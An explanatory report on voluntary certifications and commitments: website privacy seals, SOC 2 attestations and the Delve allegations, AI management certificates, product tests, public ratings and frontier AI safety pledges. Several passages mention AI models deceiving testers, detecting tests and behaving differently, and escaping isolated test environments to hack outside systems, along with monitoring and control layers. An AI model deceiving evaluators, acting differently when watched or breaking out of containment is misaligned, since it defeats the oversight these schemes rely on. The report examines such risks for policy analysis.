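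The nuclear case is weaker evidence than it looks. Nuclear power involved few companies, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that tempts chemical companies to skimp on safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company usually joins such a scheme at about the same time, so researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. Rees's favourable verdict therefore rests on a close study of one institution, while the unfavourable verdict on Responsible Care rests on thousands of plants.

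That comparison was possible only because American law made chemical plants publish their emissions, whether or not they had joined the code. Without those public reports, the main evidence on Responsible Care would have been the members' own assessments, signed by their chief executives. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

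## Website privacy seals and corporate security attestations

*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal, then the best known, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Websites, unlike American chemical plants, do not have to report the harm they do, so the paper relied on automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor. SOC 2, a security report that software firms buy from accountants, has been far more successful with business buyers. No law requires it, but a supplier without one may lose contracts. It is harder to establish whether these reports make data safer.

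### What a website did to earn the TRUSTe seal

Someone who types an email address into a website cannot see whether the owner sells it, so online privacy is a credence attribute. In the late 1990s, a group of reputable companies backed the TRUSTe privacy seal as an alternative to privacy rules that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was threatening to write. The FTC endorsed such seals in 1999.

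At first a site needed only a privacy policy to get TRUSTe's seal, whatever the policy said. Later it also had to certify its own practices, disclose how it collected and used personal information, and take part in TRUSTe's complaints process. It paid up to $7,999 a year. Some of the rules repeated existing duties, since federal law already required marketing emails to offer a way to unsubscribe and the card networks already required sites to encrypt card numbers.

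TRUSTe had a small staff and relied on users to report problems. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. In 2004 it cleared the site Gratis Internet after users complained, but a case brought by New York's attorney general later revealed that the site had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people. Edelman (2006) points out that a certifier earns a fee only for the certificates it issues.

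### How Edelman tested the seal

SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form it found a different email address, then counted the messages that arrived. It also downloaded the programs sites offered, installed them on isolated virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites and matched SiteAdvisor's ratings to membership of TRUSTe and of a stricter scheme, BBBOnLine.

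| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Most sealed sites were harmless, but they were slightly more likely to be harmful than sites without the seal. One member of the seal program, Maxmoolah, offered free gifts, and an address given to it received 485 emails a week. Another, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that sometimes installed itself without consent and disguised itself as a printer driver.

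TRUSTe's members may have failed more tests partly because they ran complicated sites with more to test. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the link between the seal and untrustworthiness was about half as strong, but still statistically significant. It also remained after he controlled for site popularity.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards distrust. It said that two of the four sites Edelman had named were no longer members and that a third had appeared on its list by mistake. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. TRUSTe's objection about privacy is partly fair, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general honesty, which is closer to what SiteAdvisor measured.

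### Why the worse sites wanted the seal more

An invented example shows how adverse selection works. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous shop would gain only $4,000 because its customers already trust it. An honest but unknown shop would gain $8,000. An unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' details would gain $20,000, because few people would sign up without reassurance. If the certifier accepts anyone who pays, the two unknown sites buy the seal and half the holders are dishonest.

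Suppose the certifier inspects applicants, catches the dishonest site four times out of five and keeps the fee from those it rejects. The dishonest site's expected gain then falls to $4,000, less than the fee, so only the honest shop still applies.

Edelman argues that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites held the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones.

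BBBOnLine charged nearly as much as TRUSTe, up to $7,000 a year, so price does not explain its better record. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, an American business association that handles consumer complaints, have a satisfactory complaints record, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Only three of its members' sites were bad, so its advantage over unsealed sites could be due to chance. Its checks were slow. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the privacy seal to newcomers. Holders of the bureau's other seal, which had lighter checks and some 50,000 members, were somewhat less trustworthy.

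Sites would stop paying for a seal if users learned that it meant nothing, but Edelman suggests that users learn slowly. TRUSTe's early members were reputable, and large companies such as Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal, so later, less trustworthy members could profit from the reputation those companies had built. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 1.8 per cent in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

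### The Federal Trade Commission's case

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. According to FTC (2015), the company had promised to recheck every member each year but missed more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. It had also let members describe it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its checks. It admitted no wrongdoing and called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe said the missed checks were less than 10 per cent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

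The payment came to less than $200 for each missed check, while a seal could cost a site almost $8,000 a year. FTC (2014) warned other companies that seals are persuasive "especially for credence claims". The case concerned what TRUSTe had said about itself and set no standard for the websites. Even if TRUSTe had done every check, a site with a poor record could have passed, because the rules required so little.

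### What a SOC 2 examiner checks

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011. A SOC 2 report is an independent examiner's attestation of whether a company's controls meet stated criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The examiner must be a licensed accounting firm.

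The company's managers decide which systems the report covers. They describe those systems and the controls that protect them, such as who may open a customer's files, and state that the controls are suitable. The examiner tests samples of evidence and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. The report lists the tests and their results, so a customer can see which controls failed. It is mainly for the company's customers, and the company does not have to publish it.

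SOC 2 reports can vary in scope. The accounting firm CBIZ analysed 73 of them in 2024 and found that all covered security, 75 per cent covered availability and 64 per cent covered confidentiality. CBIZ also found that many reports with eight to ten failed controls still carried no qualification in the examiner's opinion. A customer who reads only the opinion can therefore miss faults that the examiner recorded.

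PCI DSS, the payment card security standard written by Visa, Mastercard and other card networks, sets specific technical rules, whereas a company under SOC 2 chooses its own controls. Large merchants need an outside assessment every year, while many smaller ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire.

### How customers made the reports a condition of business

Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores checking account balances for the bank Capital One. The bank and its auditor need to know that AWS keeps these records accurate and safe, but letting every customer send in auditors would seriously disrupt AWS. It therefore pays the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its systems, and customers rely on the result. One examination covered 92 controls.

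Schoenfeld (2020) explains in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* that a supplier without a SOC report may lose sales, because some customers will not hand over their data without one and others may fail to get a clean audit opinion on their own accounts. The law therefore creates demand for these reports indirectly. It requires public companies to have audited accounts, their auditors ask about important suppliers, and the suppliers buy reports. This applies mainly to SOC 1, the related report on controls that affect customers' accounts. The audit firm KPMG says some organisations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue working with a supplier.

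The card networks can enforce PCI DSS more directly. They bind the banks that process card payments, and the banks bind the shops by contract. A shop that refuses to comply risks fines or losing the ability to take cards, which few could survive.

*Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024) gives the best figures on the share of companies that receive SOC audits. In 2019, 29 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, received them. The share was about 62 per cent among the index's information technology companies and about 65 per cent among 50 randomly chosen smaller ones. The figures do not separate SOC 1 from SOC 2, and for most companies they rest on a reply from the investor relations department. Uptake is probably higher than any of these figures among firms that hold other companies' data, because the samples include companies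 with little need for such a report, such as mining companies and some technology companies.

The audits are expensive for large companies. Schoenfeld associates them with an extra $900,000 a year in audit-related fees, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid $6.2 million in 2018. Companies would be unlikely to pay this much unless the reports brought them business, but a report can win a contract without making the supplier more secure.

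### Better security or more paperwork

A study like Edelman's would need a list of the companies with SOC 2 reports and a measure of their security. TRUSTe published a list of its members, but Schoenfeld had to contact most of the S&P 500 to learn which companies had a SOC audit, and some would not say which kind. Breaches are a poor measure of security because companies that hold the most valuable data attract the most attacks and are the most likely to need a report. Schoenfeld's study covers uptake and fees but does not measure breaches.

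A compliant company can still suffer a breach. The American retailer Target said it had passed its PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million customers' card details. Individual cases like this can't show whether the standard works, because they don't show how many thefts it prevented elsewhere.

SOC 2 may improve security because a company has to write down its controls and an outsider looks for evidence that they operate. The failures that CBIZ counted suggest that many examiners do look. But SOC 2 may also just produce paperwork, because the company chooses and pays its examiner, as the factories in Gujarat did.

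Software vendors have made this problem worse. Dozens now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC examinations, which can save work by letting examiners draw records directly from a client's systems. But some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours, and they refer clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* quotes an examiner who says some firms' reports are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". The examiners it quotes compete with these firms, so they have an interest in criticizing them. Still, examiners in these networks have a clear incentive to please the vendor, because displeasing it may lose them every client it refers, rather than a single fee. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns members about contracts that make them financially dependent on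 a vendor or let it control their access to evidence.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software that it said used AI to get companies through SOC 2 in days. In March 2026 an anonymous customer alleged in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, supplied invented minutes of board meetings, and used accounting firms that approved its reports without proper checks. The customer also said that Delve had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a 200-hour security test included. At Schoenfeld's $300 an hour, $6,000 would buy 20 hours of an examiner's time. A small start-up needs a much smaller examination than Alphabet does, but 20 hours is still little time for one.

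Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not conduct audits and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, according to TechInformed. It attributed the similarity between reports to standard templates, according to Inc. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Delve offered its customers free new audits. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its programme.

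Whoever is right about Delve, the anonymous customer admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken too long. The company wanted the report so that it could sell to larger companies, which required the report but not the security it described.

Nobody knows how common such reports are. *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, says they are probably unusual, but that buyers often accept reports without examining their scope or methods. If the allegations are true, buyers accepted near-identical reports from hundreds of companies, and a leaked spreadsheet revealed the pattern.

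### Who loses when a mark is false

| | TRUSTe seal | SOC 2 report | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on it | Website visitors | Corporate customers | Card networks and banks |
| Who chooses the examiner | No outside examiner; the site chose TRUSTe | The supplier | The merchant, or none for many small ones |
| What a failing company risks | The seal, in theory | Contracts | Fines or losing card payments |

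Corporate buyers demanded reports from suppliers, while website visitors never required TRUSTe's seal before using a site, because the buyers had more to lose and more ways to insist. A company that trusts a bad supplier may lose its own customers' records and face claims from them. It also has a purchasing department, a contract and often other suppliers to choose from. A visitor who trusted a bad website lost some privacy and usually never learned why they were getting junk mail.

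Having their own money at risk also helps to explain how quickly customers reacted to the Delve allegations. Several well-known clients, including the software company Lovable, soon announced that they were moving to rival platforms. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models and had reportedly used Delve, said it would seek new certificates. By contrast, hundreds of sites went on paying for the TRUSTe seal after Edelman circulated his findings about it in 2006. But having money at risk protects a buyer only if someone reads the report. A financial auditor who relies on a SOC 1 report has to sign an opinion partly based on it, while a purchasing clerk may only need to record that a SOC 2 report exists. SOC 1 reports are probably read more carefully for that reason, though no study has compared them.

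TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. According to Schoenfeld, customers usually cannot hold a SOC examiner liable for a breach either, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a false report may themselves face legal claims. Accountants can lose their licences, however. The AICPA can discipline its members and refer firms to the state boards that license them.

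Accounting firms also review one another's work, and the AICPA tightened these reviews in May 2026. Under its new guidance, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers should compare several of a suspect firm's SOC 2 files, often about five, because one is often too few to judge the firm. The guidance treats identical reports, risk assessments and tests across clients as a breach of professional standards. This would catch the template reports that critics describe, but a new firm's first review is normally due 18 months after it enrols. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that the same people could close one firm and open another before then.

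## Certificates and ratings now offered for AI products

Corporate customers that required SOC 2 reports from their suppliers now buy AI as well, and the main certificate for AI companies closely resembles SOC 2. Several leading developers hold this certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers a company's procedures for managing AI but provides little information about how its models behave. Newer schemes examine finished products, and some outside groups rate AI developers with or without their consent.

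### What an AI company can buy

| What the scheme examines | Scheme | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| The company's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | A private certification body |
| Risk management for one product | BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment | BSI |
| A finished application, such as a chatbot | BSI's AI Performance Assessment | BSI |
| An AI agent | AIUC-1 | An outside auditor |
| Licences for training data | Fairly Trained | Fairly Trained |
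| Whether a person made the work | At least eight "human-made" labels | Anyone from nobody to a team of auditors |

BSI, the British standards body, launched its two product schemes on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Under the risk-management scheme, products that the law does not require anyone to check can earn a certificate and a mark. BSI also opened a pilot for makers of high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, who must comply with the European Union's AI Act from December 2027.

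AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that both certifies and insures AI agents. An insurer that has to pay when an agent fails has a better reason to test it properly than an examiner who earns only a fee. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, certifies models whose developers had permission to use their training data. Its first nine certificate holders were mostly small companies that generate music. The certificate matters to musicians and writers, but a model trained entirely on licensed books can still give dangerous advice.

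*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that firms are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check that they comply.

### How an examiner checks a company's management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to the think tank CEPA. An annex lists 38 controls. The company declares which apply to it and justifies leaving out the rest, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

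NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the rules for the audit in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In the first stage, the examiner reads the company's AI policy, its risk assessment and the documents describing its system, then reports on whether the company is ready for the second stage. In the second stage, the examiner interviews staff, watches processes and checks a sample of records. This stage takes about one to three weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.

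The company must correct any major fault before it gets the certificate, but needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. It lasts three years, with a yearly check that takes about a third as long as the first audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

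Some of the rules address the faults that have damaged SOC 2. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. If a consultant claims that certification would be faster or cheaper with a particular certifier, that certifier must act to correct the claim. Clients still choose and pay their certifier, and may object to individual auditors.

In an invented example, a developer's policy requires a vice-president's signature before the release of any model caught deceiving testers in more than 5 per cent of trials. One model deceives them in 40 per cent of trials, and the vice-president signs. The examiner finds the test results and the signature on file, so the company has followed its policy. The examiner can ask whether the policy fits the company's own assessment of the risks, but the standard sets no maximum rate of deception for a pass.

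Certifiers acknowledge this limit. EY CertifyPoint (2026) certified Google's energy management under the same general audit rules, and states on the certificate that it offers no assurance about Google's performance. CEPA similarly notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Companies' announcements can leave a broader impression. Anthropic (2025) listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as a key element of its certified framework. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for such testing, but gives no information about the results.

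A customer may also struggle to check the certificate. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells audits of such claims, found that the international database of certificates does not let users list those a certifier has issued. The British accreditor's public register did not mention the standard nine months after BSI announced its accreditation. A customer therefore has to ask the supplier for its certificate number, its certifier's accreditation and the list of controls it left out.

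ISO published its rules for certifiers in July 2025, about 19 months after the standard itself, so accreditors judged the first certifiers against more general requirements. Google Cloud's certificate, announced in December 2024, and Anthropic's, announced the next month, both date from that period. They still have some value, but neither is due for a full renewal audit until about the end of 2027, with only shorter yearly checks before then.

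### Which companies hold it and what their customers want

About 350 organisations worldwide held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by mid-2026, according to NovelVista, which sells training in the standard. The figure comes from industry estimates because ISO keeps no official count. In April, BSI (2026), which sells the certificates, also described the number of holders as small. Many more organisations seem to be interested than certified. In a BSI survey reported in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. But this could mean anything from reading the standard to booking an audit, and BSI profits if other organisations feel they are falling behind.

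CEPA names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders, so at least three frontier AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are certified for some or all of their AI work. The scope varies by company. OpenAI's system covers its consumer and business products and its models, according to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app. The certificate that Microsoft announced covers a security assistant and the models it offers through its Azure cloud service.

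Most of the other known holders sell software to businesses. Salesforce holds the certificate for its AI agents and for the AI features in Slack, its messaging service. Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring computer systems, says customers and auditors are demanding proof that suppliers manage AI responsibly. The audit firm BDO says in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that companies that use AI only internally seek the certificate less often. One would expect this pattern if companies buy the certificate to win contracts.

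Business customers still seem to care more about their data than about a model's conduct. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists which of three audits cover each of its eight business products, and all three concern security or privacy. BSI cites research in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Their answers, given in a survey paid for or chosen by a seller of validation, don't show whether they would reject a supplier without it.

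Investors might also demand certificates. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. This evidence is limited because the sample is small and the paper argues for a new kind of AI certificate.

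The effect of ISO/IEC 42001 on what companies do is harder to judge than its uptake. IBM says it obtained a certificate for its Granite models in under three months and that the auditors found no faults. A company that passes so quickly was probably already doing most of what the standard requires, like the egg farms that were cage-free before certification. The standard may have changed more at smaller firms. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, which makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards gave the company "structure" for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

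### What a test of a finished chatbot shows

BSI's performance test comes closer to measuring what a user experiences. If a bank builds a chatbot from another company's language model and its own documents, BSI would test the finished chatbot, including the bank's instructions, its document search and the filters that block bad answers. Biometric Update reports that the tests can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. According to BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, the examiners use defined, measurable criteria and realistic uses. The bank receives an independent evaluation of the chatbot's strengths and areas for improvement, which it can show to customers.

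A chatbot that gave wrong answers 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of answering 300 test questions without a mistake (0.99 to the power of 300). A perfect score on 300 questions therefore cannot rule out an error rate close to 1 per cent. If the bank's customers ask a million questions a month, that would be up to 10,000 wrong answers. Even this calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask.

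The result also applies only to the version that BSI tested. The bank may add documents the next week, or the company that supplies the model may update it. The measures that Biometric Update lists concern the quality of answers, so they would not reveal whether an agent with access to the bank's systems would cheat on a task or conceal a mistake.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues object more generally to tests like this one. They argue that tests measure a system's outputs in controlled conditions, while customers need to know its effects once people use it at work. They add that advanced models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. They propose basing certificates on evidence of real-world outcomes. Such certificates would be more informative, but they would require a comparison with what would have happened without the AI. Comparisons of this kind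 have proved difficult even for forests that satellites photograph every year.

### Fact sheets that suppliers write themselves

Public agencies that buy AI often ask suppliers to describe their own products. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, uses a fact sheet with 23 open questions on topics such as training data and performance. The coalition publishes many of the completed sheets, but its reviews mainly check that nothing is missing, and each agency has to judge the answers itself.

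Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 suppliers and officials. Suppliers were good at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top mark for this. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but no sheet reported a test on public data that an agency could compare with a rival's.

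The interviews help to explain why. Suppliers saw the sheets as a chance to advertise, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. They also worried that competitors would read any sensitive information they published. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the same problem for AI companies in general. A firm that documents its weaknesses takes on risks that a less open firm avoids, because rivals and anyone who wants to sue it can use the information.

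The buyers were partly responsible too. One official said they only wanted to know how the AI solved the problem, not the technical details of how it worked. Agencies often fell back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as signs of basic competence, although these do not cover bias or whether a model suits the job. Some participants found the sheets useful for starting conversations in which suppliers disclosed more. One supplier gave imperfect but candid answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it.

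The sample is small and comes from suppliers willing to fill in the form, so the average supplier may disclose even less. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition during the study, which gave them little reason to be harsh about its fact sheet.

### Experiments with labels on AI

A label could also influence ordinary users, as the Fair Trade label influenced some coffee shoppers. In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) conducted 12 interviews and surveyed 302 people. A certification label raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and the effect was larger when the stakes were higher. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy but would do less for worries about how well the AI performed.

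A later study, however, *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. That would favor well-known bodies such as BSI, at least until their seals prove unreliable. It also suggests that a new scheme cannot rely on its logo alone.

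Neither study can show what people do when a choice requires money or time. The coffee-labelling study could, because it measured sales. A comparable test for AI would show the label to a random selection of an app's visitors and count sign-ups.

Labels can also make people trust something less than they should. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. This gives writers and publishers a reason to claim that their work involved no AI.

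### Labels for work made by people

At least eight organisations were competing to certify "human-made" work in March 2026, according to a BBC count reported in PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). They hope for recognition like the Fair Trade logo's. Their checks range from labels that anyone can download, free or for a fee, with little scrutiny, to a scheme that uses analysts and AI-detection software, according to The News International's *Global push grows for ‘Human-Made’ labels as AI use expand*. The Australian company Proudly Human audits each stage of a book's publication. The British publisher Faber and Faber puts its own "Human Written" stamp on some books.

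The labels with few checks have the weakness that Edelman found in website privacy seals. A writer who relied on a chatbot can download the label as freely as one who did not, and gains at least as much from it. If readers cannot tell a strict label from a loose one, a publisher who pays for audits gets little in return.

The schemes also lack a common definition. Labels could differ on whether to accept a novel whose author wrote every sentence but used software to check spelling, look up facts or suggest a title. The News International quotes the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, who warns that AI is now so common that it is hard to say what "AI-free" means. She would prefer more comprehensive certification to a label that a work either has or lacks. A tiered label could separate a book whose author used a spelling checker from one that a model drafted, though its lower grades would be even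 harder to check.

### Public ratings that need no consent

A company has to apply for a certificate, but anyone can rate a product that the public can use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades leading developers. The panel uses public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and it still grades companies that don't answer. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+ overall, or above D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI systems that humans cannot control.

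An index like this grades a whole company. A rater can also test each of the company's models, which helps a customer choose between them. A certificate for the company's management of AI cannot settle that choice, because one model may behave much worse than another produced under the same management.

Certificates and ratings also differ in who controls what the public learns.

| | Certificate | Public rating |
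|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The company applies | The rater chooses whom to rate |
| Who pays | The company | The rater or its funders |
| What the examiner can see | Internal records and staff | Released products, public documents and volunteered answers |
| What the public sees | That the company passed | Good and bad scores |

A company that fails a certification audit can stay uncertified, and customers cannot tell it from one that never applied. A bad rating, by contrast, is public, and the company cannot withdraw from it. Edelman's study of privacy seals relied on ratings of this kind. Raters also have less reason than certifiers to please the companies they judge, unless those companies pay them for other work.

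This independence leaves raters with less access than certifiers can have. Raters can test publicly available models, but they cannot inspect models that a developer keeps for its own staff or read the records of what went wrong during training. A certifier could see both if its client included them in the scope of the audit. Developers can also train their models to do well on a public test once they know what it contains, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use. A supplier that loses its certificate may be in breach of a contract that requires one, but a poor rating has consequences only if customers read it and act on it.

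## Voluntary safety commitments by the leading AI developers

Public raters cannot see the models that an AI developer keeps for its own staff, but an auditor can if the developer grants access. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House and promised to have outsiders check their safety controls. The accord carries no penalties, and the companies gave themselves until 31 December to hire the auditors. Frontier AI developers, which train some of the world's most capable models, have made public safety promises since 2023. They have mostly kept the promises that required more testing or publishing a document, but outsiders have rarely been able to check the rest.

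### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release with help from outside experts, sharing information about risks, and guarding model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model.

A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, 2024). Inflection declined to comment. The other six said that internal and external testers now probed their models for flaws, which the magazine rated as good. It found that information sharing needed more work and that the commitments had brought no meaningful transparency or accountability.

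The magazine's evidence came largely from the companies. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University said it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments. This question of additional effect is harder to answer for AI than for palm oil because there are so few AI developers to compare.

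In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework setting out how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to the results. Four more have joined since. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with a published framework, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one by the time of that count.

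The frameworks also vary in how much they commit a company to do. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. But it judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A company that promises to hold back a "too dangerous" model without giving a number can decide what the phrase means after seeing the test results.

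The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is also voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it that summer, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, but they don't have to use the code's methods.

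### The White House accord

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most powerful models. President Trump and company executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence 17 days later. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.)

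Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign it. The accord sets out four layers of control, and on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for them.

| Layer | Its job | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use | Plan announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
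| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Read the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Suppose a developer has software that should raise an alarm whenever a model under test tries to reach the internet. The internal team compares the alarms with network records and finds that the software missed 3 of 50 attempts. The outside auditor stages its own attempts and finds a similar failure rate. The board committee reads both reports and asks management why the fault is still there a month later.

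Under the accord, management could release a model even after an auditor finds a serious problem. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq points out that the accord does not prescribe what the committee must do in that case. It also sets no qualifications for auditors, rules on their independence or methods for their tests. Companies need not publish the results, and no federal agency supervises them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

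Some supporters see the loose wording as a strength. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes that companies can choose their auditors without waiting for the government to license them. It also expects the audits to help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake after an accident. According to the Mondaq commentary, a duty to keep effective controls may also age better than detailed technical rules, since the technology changes so fast. But Gujarat's factories had the same freedom, and the auditors they chose and paid gave them false pollution reports.

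Some of the promises are easy to check because they have December dates, such as having an auditor by December 31. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a signed contract would be enough to meet the December date. The promised board meeting is only an aim.

The auditors are also due a month before the standards. According to CNA (2026), the White House said the companies had promised "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each will write its own. An auditor could then confirm that a company meets its own standards without showing how they compare with a rival's.

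### Further pledges in Paris and London

In November ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, also joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut their systems down when things go wrong. The shutdown promise goes further than anything in the White House accord. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, and that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

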